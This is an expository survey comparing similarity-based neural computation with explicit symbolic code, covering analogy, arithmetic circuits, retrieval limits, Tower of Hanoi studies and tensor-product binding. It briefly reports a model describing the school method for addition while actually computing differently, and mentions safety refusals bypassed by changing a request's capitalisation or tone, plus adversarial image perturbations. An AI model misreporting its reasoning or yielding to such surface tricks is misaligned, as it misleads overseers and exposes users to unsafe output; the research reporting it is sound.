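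Averaging fails more subtly on the "pet fish" problem. A guppy is a typical pet fish, but not a typical pet or a typical fish. Suppose three numbers record whether an animal lives in a home, lives in water and has fur. A typical pet is (1, 0, 1), a typical fish is (0, 1, 0) and a guppy is (1, 1, 0). The average of pet and fish is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The guppy is 0.87 away from this average, compared with 1 from "fish" and 1.41 from "pet", so averaging correctly rates it as a better example of a pet fish than of a pet or a fish. But averaging also implies that the ideal pet fish is half-covered in fur and spends half its time in water. People instead take the home from "pet" and the water and bare skin from "fish", which is the selective borrowing that Fauconnier and Turner describe.

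The rule `pet(x) and fish(x)` correctly counts a guppy as both, but it can't rank a guppy above a pet shark as an example of a pet fish. A programmer would have to add a measure of typicality and rules for which concept supplies which property. Trained networks can also go beyond averaging, either by learning a separate vector for "houseboat" or by marking each component vector with its role before adding them, which is a form of variable binding.

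### Analogy by matching structure

Some analogies depend almost entirely on structure. An atom looks nothing like the solar system, but physicists once thought electrons circled the nucleus as planets circle the sun. According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people draw an analogy by lining up two sets of relations. In the solar system, `attracts(sun, planet)` causes `orbits(planet, sun)`. Matching that orbit to `orbits(electron, nucleus)` pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, which suggests a new relation, `attracts(nucleus, electron)`.

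*Representation and Computation in Cognitive Models* (Forbus, Liang and Rabkina, 2017) describes programs that work this way. One scored in the 75th percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Another applied what it had learned from only one or two worked examples to new problems from a physics exam. A third judged whether statements such as "Barack Obama's nationality is American" were likely to be true. It matched the best vector-based systems with far fewer examples, and it could explain its conclusions.

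These programs need a description made of relations before they can start. The physics problems averaged 87 relations each. The program that solved the shape puzzles worked out its own descriptions, but from digital pen strokes, not the pixels of a photograph. Most of the difficulty of perception is in producing such a description from pixels.

### Fuzzy edges, noise and learning

Similarity suits perception partly because many everyday categories have no exact definition. People are quicker to accept that a robin is a bird than that a goose is. Vectors can represent this difference without extra machinery, by placing "robin" closer to "bird" than "goose" is. A hand-written definition of a bird needs a list of features, exceptions for birds that lack some of them, and a separate score for typicality.

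Vectors also degrade gradually. If a fault zeroes a random tenth of a vector's entries, and the entries are similar in size, the damaged vector still has a cosine similarity of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the original. Deleting a random tenth of the characters in the spam program would almost certainly stop it from running. Programmers can protect code with backup copies and error checks, but they have to add these themselves.

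This tolerance applies to random noise, not to deliberately designed noise. Forbus and colleagues cite experiments in which changes too small for people to notice altered a network's label for a picture, and others in which a network labeled what looked like static as a cheetah with high confidence. Small changes can alter a network's output when they add up. Suppose a node adds up 10,000 pixels, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. If each pixel changes by one small unit in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by √10,000, or 100 units. If an attacker matches each change to the sign of its weight, the total moves by 10,000 units. Forbus and colleagues take such failures as evidence that these networks don't see as people do.

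Gradual change also makes learning possible, because it lets gradient descent work out which way to adjust each weight. The spam program's test, `link_count > 3`, doesn't change gradually. Replacing the 3 with 3.2 or 3.9 would not change how any email is classified, but replacing it with 4 would flip the classification of every four-link email that depends on this test. Between such jumps, the error stays the same, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the number.

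Software can still learn such rules by trying changes and keeping those that help, as it does with decision trees. But twenty thresholds with ten settings each already give 10²⁰ combinations, although a good search method would try only a small fraction of them. Backpropagation avoids this search, even with billions of weights. It doesn't require perfectly smooth functions. ReLU, for example, has a sharp corner at zero but a usable slope everywhere else.

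The smoothness that makes a neural network trainable also helps it blend concepts. In a total such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the weights and the inputs play the same part, so a function that changes gradually with its weights usually changes gradually with its inputs too. It can therefore give a reasonable answer for an input between two familiar ones.

### Are concepts vectors?

The most ambitious argument for similarity is that human concepts are themselves vectors. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues make this argument in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024). People use concepts to judge similarity, list features, give definitions, draw analogies and build theories, and psychologists have often proposed a different kind of representation for each task. They argue that a single vector could serve all these tasks if each transformed it in its own way. Even a category invented on the spot, such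 as things to save from a fire, can be a point in the same space as ordinary words.

Defenders of vector representations argue that vectors can handle logic, because a system of vectors with suitable operations can represent trees, logical statements and whole programs. They compare this to the way a computer that has only whole numbers can work with fractions. It stores a/b as the pair (a, b) and adds two pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). Nothing in the pair marks a as the numerator. It gets that meaning from how the rules use it, just as vectors can get their meaning from the operations applied to them.

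Forbus and colleagues give the strongest objection. They argue that a plan, an explanation or an analogy depends on which thing has which relation to which other thing, and a list of features doesn't record that. They also doubted that vectors could handle the number of relations people use. The part of the Cyc knowledge base they used had more than 28,000 kinds of relation, at least ten times as many as the vector systems of the time could handle.

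The doubt about scale is much less convincing now that language models can discuss almost any subject that people write about. Piantadosi and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including a text version of Raven's matrices. But Liu and colleagues note other evidence that such abilities may not extend beyond familiar formats.

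The point about structure is harder to dismiss. If a vector system handles an analogy by encoding relations and following exact rules for them, then the structure produces the analogy and the vectors only store that structure. Piantadosi and colleagues largely accept this, and present their view as a way to unite vectors with symbols. But they acknowledge a conflict between two advantages they claim for vectors, storing structure and capturing similarity. The methods for storing structure often rely on random vectors, which are easy to tell apart. A random vector for "horse" is no closer to "donkey" than to "truck", so it loses the similarities that made blending easy. Learned vectors keep those similarities but are harder to tell apart. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that each task could use its own transformed version of a shared vector, and they leave the details to future work.

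## Which tasks does similarity-based computation do badly?

Similarity can mislead when a task has one exact answer and near misses are worthless, as in arithmetic, looking up records and following long procedures. A number halfway between two telephone numbers, for example, is no use for calling either, even though a point halfway between two concepts can represent something useful. Networks can do all of these tasks, but often only with special training or room to write out their working, while a short program does them exactly from the start.

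### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A program can add numbers of any length by working column by column from right to left and carrying when a column reaches ten. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, made of features that mostly respond to something recognisable, and followed which features activated which others. They then checked their findings by suppressing or swapping features in the model itself.

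The model used two paths at once. In one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. In the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Only 95 is close to 92 and ends in 5, so the two paths together gave the exact answer.

The approximate path can be inaccurate because the other path fixes the last digit, but its estimate has to be within five of the right answer. An estimate of 89, for example, would have been closer to 85 than to 95. For two six-digit numbers, this method would need either an estimate accurate to a few parts per million or further exact paths for the other digits and their carries, whereas a program would only need to repeat its loop more times.

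When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, but nothing required its own way of adding to match them. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence of how it computed an answer.

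The same features also added numbers in text that contained no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helped to predict the year of publication, 1995. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. A programmer would have had to anticipate this use of addition. These examples are selected successes, however, since the tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

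### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In multiplication, very similar inputs can need quite different outputs. For example, 8,331 × 5,015 is 41,779,965, while 8,332 × 5,015 is 41,784,980. The products differ by about 0.01%, but four of their eight digits are different.

Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025). It got about 1% of products entirely right, but about 81% of individual digits. A network with 12 layers did no better. Both quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end, but never learned the four in between.

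The school method shows what makes the middle digits hard. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a₀, a₁ and so on and b₀, b₁ and so on. The total for column k of the product is

t(k) = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1.

The last digit of t(k) goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 12 × 34, the column totals are 2×4 = 8, then 2×3 + 1×4 = 10, then 1×3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit numbers, the total for column 3 includes four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. Knowing only some of these ten products barely helps predict the last digit of the total, so learning them one at a time reduces the error very little. This is probably why gradient descent got stuck.

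Bai and colleagues found two ways to fix the problem. The first was to include written working in the training examples and gradually remove it until only the question and answer remained. That network got every product in the test right. The second was to leave out the written working but train the network to predict each t(k) as well as the answer, which gave 99% accuracy. Both fixes worked on the small network that had failed before, so its size had not caused the failure.

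In the network that had started with written working, attention heads in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products. Heads in the second layer then fetched the products needed for each column. A program does much the same with named variables, but here researchers had to supply the names afterwards.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the second fix uses an extra training target specific to multiplication. Someone has to know how to calculate the column totals to train the model on them, and anyone who knows that could write a multiplication program instead.

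*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication is hard for transformers because of how their computation is laid out, not because multiplication itself makes each digit depend on many distant ones. In the school method, each step uses only two digits and a carry. The paper also notes that standard transformers almost completely fail to multiply numbers longer than those they trained on, whereas a program's loop works at any length.

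### Searching by closeness

Looking up records is hard for a different reason: the system has to keep many items apart. Many search systems give each document and each query a single embedding, then return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that this design limits which groups of documents a query can return.

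A two-dimensional case shows why. Four documents with embeddings of length 1 lie on a circle, and the two closest to any query are neighbours on that circle. Four documents form six pairs, but only four of them are neighbours, so no query can retrieve either of the other two pairs as its closest two documents, wherever the documents lie on the circle. A third dimension solves the problem, because the documents can then sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every corner is next to every other.

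The theorem covers any number of documents n, results k and dimensions d. It assumes that every right document has to outscore every wrong one by at least 2γ, to leave room for noise. If every group of k documents is to be the result of some query, then

(number of groups of k documents) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

This follows because each group needs its own query vector, and the required gap in scores forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the vectors therefore don't overlap, and only a limited number of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.

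With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, a system needs at least 12 dimensions to be able to return every pair of documents, 425 for every group of 100, and 3,296 for every group of 1,000. Most web search uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096. Real requirements are higher than the theorem's minimums. Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to fit the right answers, ignoring language, and still needed more than 18 dimensions to cover every pair among 100 documents, compared with the theorem's minimum of 4.

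The paper also introduces LIMIT, a dataset that tests the problem in ordinary language. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things an invented person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing, and two people do. All the correct answers come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them.

Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. In a smaller version of the test with only the 46 relevant people, the best model found fewer than 60% of the right documents in its top two results. Training a model on similar questions hardly helped.

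BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the query's words, came close to a perfect score. But it matches words exactly, so its advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". Similarity handles this kind of variation well. On the small version, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for the embedding model Qwen3, and it did worse than most of the embedding models.

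The theorem can't fully explain the low scores, because models with over a thousand dimensions failed the 46-person version, for which twelve are enough when researchers adjust the vectors directly. A likely cause is that one vector has to blend dozens of interests. By the 1/√n rule for averages, a blend of 49 unrelated interests has a cosine of about 0.14 with each. A person who likes several other kinds of pizza could easily be closer to "Hawaiian pizza" than someone who likes Hawaiian pizza and 48 unrelated things.

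This weakness comes from giving each document one vector, so it doesn't apply to all networks. Weller and colleagues gave all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, which answered every query correctly. Attention allowed it to compare the words of a query with the words of each document instead of with a single vector for the whole document. That takes far more computation, so it is impractical for a first search through millions of documents.

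### Small errors over long procedures

If a system gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how many steps a system can complete with a chosen probability of success s:

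number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

A small gain in accuracy per step therefore makes much longer tasks possible. The formula assumes that errors are independent, their rate stays constant and the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues found that real models can break these assumptions in ways that make them do better or worse than the formula predicts.

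Their test, which involved no planning, gave models a list that matched words to numbers. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without writing out its working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no mistakes.

The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more errors later. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text the way it began, which normally helps them follow examples. The Qwen3 models avoided the problem when they wrote out their reasoning before each answer, even if every earlier total in the record was wrong.

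### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known test of long procedures in language models uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A few lines of code solve it for any number of disks:

```
move(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
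        print "disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal
        move(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The program moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest one, and then puts the smaller ones back on top. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255 moves and twenty take just over a million.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the trouble began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference, which suggests that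 the models had trouble carrying out the steps as well as discovering them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiment's design caused much of the failure. In one puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river without leaving any actor with someone else's agent. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, but the study marked models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also pointed out that some models deliberately cut their long lists of moves short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though the trial was small.

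The criticism of the river puzzle was right, and Apple's revised paper considers only crossings with fewer than six pairs. But the models failed even with three pairs, which need just 11 moves. The argument about length is less convincing. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of space.

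A partial replication supports both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a limited number of moves at a time, so no answer had to be very long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But it reliably solved a river crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, while struggling with five pairs and a boat for three. So the number of moves alone doesn't determine how hard a puzzle is for a model.

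Lawsen took the correct programs as evidence that the models could reason about the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to test reasoning without tools, much as a maths teacher might ban software from an exam. The useful finding for choosing between neural networks and code is that a model can often write an exact procedure that it can't reliably carry out itself.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) later had a network carry out the procedure with 20 disks, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write long reasoning. Each request included the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and asked for just one move and the resulting position. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers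 that were too long or wrongly formatted, because these tended to contain mistakes.

The arithmetic shows why voting is so effective. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a wrong answer wins the vote about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any mistake in a million steps is about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing with no mistakes would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that repeated attempts don't tend to make the same mistake. That was mostly true here, but one move took 18 rounds of voting.

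Asking for one step at a time also keeps earlier mistakes and reasoning out of the model's input. *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, describes this as a way to stop errors from building up through the text. In the million-step run, however, an ordinary program had to pass the position from one request to the next and count the votes. Meyerson and colleagues point out that conventional computers depend on error correction too, because bits sometimes flip.

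### A single pass and written working

By late 2026, AI models had proved major theorems and were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both kinds of work involve long chains of steps where one mistake can ruin the result, so the failure at eight disks was not a general limit on neural networks. Networks are much more limited in what they can do in a single pass.

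A transformer produces each token (a word or part of a word) in one pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps it can take when each depends on the one before. Writing out the steps removes that limit, because each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. It also makes intermediate results exact. The activations behind a digit may be an uncertain mixture of 7 and 8, but the model must write one of them, and the next pass receives that digit as input. The turnstile controller described earlier did something similar when it replaced a noisy vector with the nearest known state. A wrong digit remains in the text, but the model may correct it later.

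Sinha and colleagues measured the difference by asking models to look up many numbers and give their sum in a single answer. Without writing out their working, none of the models they tested, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, could reliably handle more than six numbers. When models did write out their working, GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Sinha and colleagues caution that these 2025 results describe particular models, not permanent properties of transformers.

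More recent results show that models are steadily improving at answering questions without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and 43 sets of test questions. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people about three minutes. The question length at which models reach that rate has doubled roughly every year since 2019, but it is still far shorter than the day-long tasks they can finish when they write out their reasoning and use tools.

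Part of the benefit of a longer text doesn't depend on its content. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Its score rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included filler such as "1 2 3" before the answer. The filler contained no working, but it gave the network more positions at which to calculate. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. Newer models can therefore do some useful calculation without writing it out.

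## Can a network follow rules without built-in symbols?

A model that writes out its working can keep exact intermediate results, but at each step it still has to apply a rule to the earlier results. A rule such as "if X bites Y, then Y is hurt" holds for any X and any Y, including pairs not seen before. Explicit code gets this generality from variables, which accept any value. A network has to get it from its design or training, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether it can.

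### The argument from systematic thought

The classic case against networks is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. It argues against connectionism, the theory that the human mind is a neural network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn start from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They call this systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not "Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat", whereas native speakers don't have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals don't either. It would be strange if a trainer could teach an animal to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

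Symbol systems explain this easily because they build both thoughts from the same parts, as in `loves(john, mary)` and `loves(mary, john)`. Either name fits either slot, so a system that can construct one thought can construct the other. Rules can also depend on structure alone. For example, "P and Q" implies "P", whatever P and Q are.

The networks of the 1980s typically had a node, or a pattern across several nodes, for each thing they represented. A node for "John loves Mary" has no parts, so nothing connects it with a node for "Mary loves John". The nodes' labels help the researcher but play no role in the computation. Training could strengthen the link from "A and B" to "A" if the two often occurred together, but this would not teach the network to infer "C" from "C and D".

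Fodor and Pylyshyn also considered fixing this by giving each person a separate feature for each role. "John loves Mary" would then be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}. This fails when the network has to represent two facts at once. If we add "Bill hates Sally", the six features fit "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" equally well. A feature for each complete fact would remove the ambiguity, but 1,000 people and 100 verbs would require 100 million features. Also, if "John-agent" is an indivisible feature, it has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has a handle".

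Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could carry out the operations of a symbol system. But the network would then be only the hardware. An ordinary computer is also a network of switches that pass signals to one another, and knowing this explains little about the programs it runs. *Systematicity redux* summarises the resulting dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematic thought, it is inadequate, and if it explains such thought by implementing a "language of thought", a system of sentence-like mental symbols, it isn't an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

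This dilemma is less serious for AI than for psychology, because an engineer can accept a network that implements symbols. But if a network can follow rules only by implementing symbols, that is a reason to consider writing the symbols directly. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, also objected to Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that connectionists avoid structured representations, because there had already been numerous attempts to build them into networks.

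### Who bit whom?

To follow rules without built-in symbols, a network has to solve the binding problem, which is how to record which thing plays which role. Suppose the network represents "dog" as (2, 1), "bites" as (1, 1) and "man" as (1, 3). Adding the vectors for "dog bites man" gives (4, 5), and so does adding those for "man bites dog". The sum reflects which words are in the sentence but not who bit whom.

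Sums also lose groupings, because (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d), as *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) points out. A red square with a blue circle would therefore have the same sum as a red circle with a blue square. Recent systems that handle both pictures and text are far more complicated than a sum, but they still sometimes fail to match objects with their properties, according to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025).

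Paul Smolensky proposed a remedy in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). It represents each role by a vector too, and binds a filler (the thing that plays the role) to its role with a tensor product, which for two vectors is the outer product described earlier. Let the role vectors be biter = (0.6, 0.8) and bitten = (0.8, −0.6), which have length 1 and are at right angles. For "dog bites man", binding gives two grids, and adding them gives a third:

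```
dog ⊗ biter     =   2×0.6   2×0.8       =   1.2    1.6
                    1×0.6   1×0.8           0.6    0.8

man ⊗ bitten    =   1×0.8   1×(−0.6)    =   0.8   −0.6
                    3×0.8   3×(−0.6)        2.4   −1.8

dog bites man   =                           2.0    1.0

3.0   −1.0
```

To find out who did the biting, the network multiplies each row of the final grid by the biter vector and adds up the results:

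first row: 2.0×0.6 + 1.0×0.8 = 2

second row: 3.0×0.6 + (−1.0)×0.8 = 1

The answer is (2, 1), the vector for "dog". Using the bitten vector gives (1, 3), the vector for "man". The grid for "man bites dog" has rows (2.2, −0.4) and (2.6, 1.8), so the two sentences no longer have the same representation. The example leaves out the verb, which would need its own role and role vectors with at least three entries.

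*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. They don't have to be at right angles. If the biter vector were (1, 0) and the bitten vector were (0.6, 0.8), multiplying by the biter vector would return the dog vector plus 0.6 times the man vector. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead would return only the dog vector.

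Tensor products answer the complaint about "John-agent" because they use the same vector for John in both roles. Binding also works the same way for every filler, so a network that uses it to represent "dog bites man" can also represent "man bites dog". Other structures have roles too. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a fraction, in which 3 might fill the numerator role.

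Tensor products grow quickly as more vectors are bound together. Binding two vectors of D entries gives D² numbers, and binding three gives D³, so vectors of 1,000 entries produce a million numbers and then a billion. Nested structures, such as "the man said that the dog bit him", need this repeated binding. Shorter role vectors help, since binding a filler of 1,000 entries to a role of 10 gives only 10,000 numbers, but each level of nesting still multiplies the total. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* called tensor products "thoroughly impractical" for this reason.

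Later designs compress the grid back to D numbers. Kleyko and colleagues describe one that does this by adding certain entries together. For the two-entry vectors (a, b) and (c, d), it replaces the four products with two sums, ac + bd and ad + bc. Recovery is then noisy, so the system has to replace the result with the closest known vector, as the turnstile controller did. Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, found that the tensor product is the most compressed representation that adds bound vectors together and still allows recovery without errors, so compressing it further unavoidably loses some accuracy.

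Attention may already give transformers a form of binding. *Attention as Binding* (2025) interprets keys as roles and values as fillers, so a query for the biter would mostly retrieve the value for "dog". This comes closest to true binding when the keys are nearly at right angles to each other and most of the attention goes to a few words.

### Testing networks on new combinations

A network that can represent a rule may still not learn it. To check whether it has learned the rule, researchers leave certain combinations out of the training examples and then test the network on them.

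The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English with the sequences of actions they call for. For example, "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on it, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the standard choice for translation before transformers.

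| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, training included "jump" by itself and many combinations such as "walk twice" and "run twice". Someone who learns a new English verb immediately understands it with "twice", but the networks almost always got "jump twice" and similar commands wrong. They did much better with "turn left", probably because its action also appeared in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the JUMP action appeared only in the answer to "jump". Fodor and Pylyshyn associated this kind of gap with phrase books.

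A network's design affects how likely such gaps are. In *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) trained networks to copy sequences of five digits. They left out any sequence with a 1 in first position, any with a 2 in second position, and so on, so copying these sequences required handling a familiar digit in an unfamiliar position. They trained 100 networks of each type and counted how many could copy every possible sequence. No recurrent network could, but about a third of ordinary transformers and over two thirds of transformers with built-in tensor products could. The tensor-product transformers also needed about a tenth as many examples to learn the task when the test required no new combinations. Nearly a third of them still failed to copy every sequence, which a one-line program can do.

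Ordinary networks can also develop this kind of structure through training. Smolensky and colleagues describe a network that learned the SCAN task well. Its internal vector for a command was very close to a sum of tensor products, with each word bound to its role. To test whether the network used this structure, researchers took the vector for "jump twice", subtracted the part for "twice" and added the part for "thrice". The network's output changed from two jumps to three. In a longer command, they replaced five of the eight words in this way, and the output changed from 13 actions to the 30 that were correct for the new command. This is strong evidence that the network used the structure, but it needed training examples that covered a wide range of combinations, whereas people can use a new verb with much less help.

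Lake and Baroni addressed this problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by changing how a standard transformer is trained. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks, each with its own examples and test questions, rather than learning one task from many examples, as in ordinary training. This teaches the network how to generalise from a few examples.

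The tasks used made-up words and sequences of coloured circles. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one, while "fep" meant repeating the previous item three times. "Dax fep" therefore meant three red circles, and a learner who knew "lug" had to work out "lug fep". The meanings changed from one training task to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The network trained on 100,000 sets of rules. On each new set, its weights stayed fixed, and it had to infer the rules from examples in its input.

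Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who saw 14 examples and then answered 10 new questions. The people's answers followed the rules exactly 80.7% of the time, and the network's answers 82.4% of the time. The network also made similar mistakes, such as translating each word into one circle and ignoring "fep". But Lake and Baroni had deliberately put such mistakes in some of the network's practice answers, so the similar mistakes are weaker evidence of human-like learning than the similar accuracy.

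With this method, the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test fell below 1%. The original failure therefore came from how the networks were trained, not from a general inability to combine familiar parts. But the network still failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than those in training. By contrast, ordinary code for "fep" repeats any item or sequence three times, even one its programmer never considered.

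Later work has extended the method. Griffiths and colleagues describe networks that used meta-learning to learn new words and visual categories from a few examples, and to process longer sequences than those they had trained on. They note that changing the architecture is not enough, since networks with newer designs have also failed to generalise systematically after ordinary training on perfectly systematic data.

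Large language models get some of the same benefit without special exercises, because learning to predict varied text gives them practice at picking up patterns from context. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, wrote many new sentences, about 67% of which had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared.

Language models are still unsystematic in some surprising ways. Griffiths and colleagues cite cases in which changing the capitalisation, spelling or tone of a dangerous request led a model to give an unsafe answer. A model that followed a rule about the meaning of a request would ignore such details. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. A network that shares this weakness may therefore be a better psychological model of people than a flawless symbol system,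 but the weakness is a fault in an AI system that needs to follow a safety rule.

### Are the symbols still there?

Griffiths and colleagues argue that networks now pass the tests that psychologists once used as evidence for symbols in the mind: combining familiar parts, producing new structures and learning from a few examples. Lake, the person behind SCAN, co-wrote the paper, so he now takes a much more favourable view of networks.

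They still see a possible role for symbols, based on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves and the procedure it uses. The rules of English grammar, for example, describe which sentences are correct, but a speaker's brain may not apply those rules one by one. Symbols could similarly describe the problem of using language, while networks explain how people approximately solve it. Networks have acquired these abilities only by training on language, code and mathematics, which are all products of symbol systems.

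This weakens the case for inferring symbols in the mind from systematic behaviour, but a trained network may still build its own symbols. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest looking inside networks to check. The results so far are mixed. When one model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some of its attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining one. This looks like a small rule about repeated names that could work for any pair, but the mechanism breaks down when the sentence structure changes slightly.

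Smolensky and colleagues think intelligence needs structure and continuity at the same time. A conventional symbol system can derive "lockable" from "lock" but treats "lock" and "fasten" as unrelated, while a conventional network captures the similarity but not the derivation. They reject splitting these jobs between separate symbolic and neural parts, because a single word can need both treatments. Tensor products can also represent a filler that partly occupies two roles, which ordinary symbols cannot. In the French phrase *petit ami*, for example, the "t" sound seems to belong partly to the end of the first word and partly to the start of the second. They argue that a theory with partial roles explains sound patterns that no single theory with all-or-nothing positions can. If they are right, the network does more than implement a traditional symbol system, and so avoids the dilemma.

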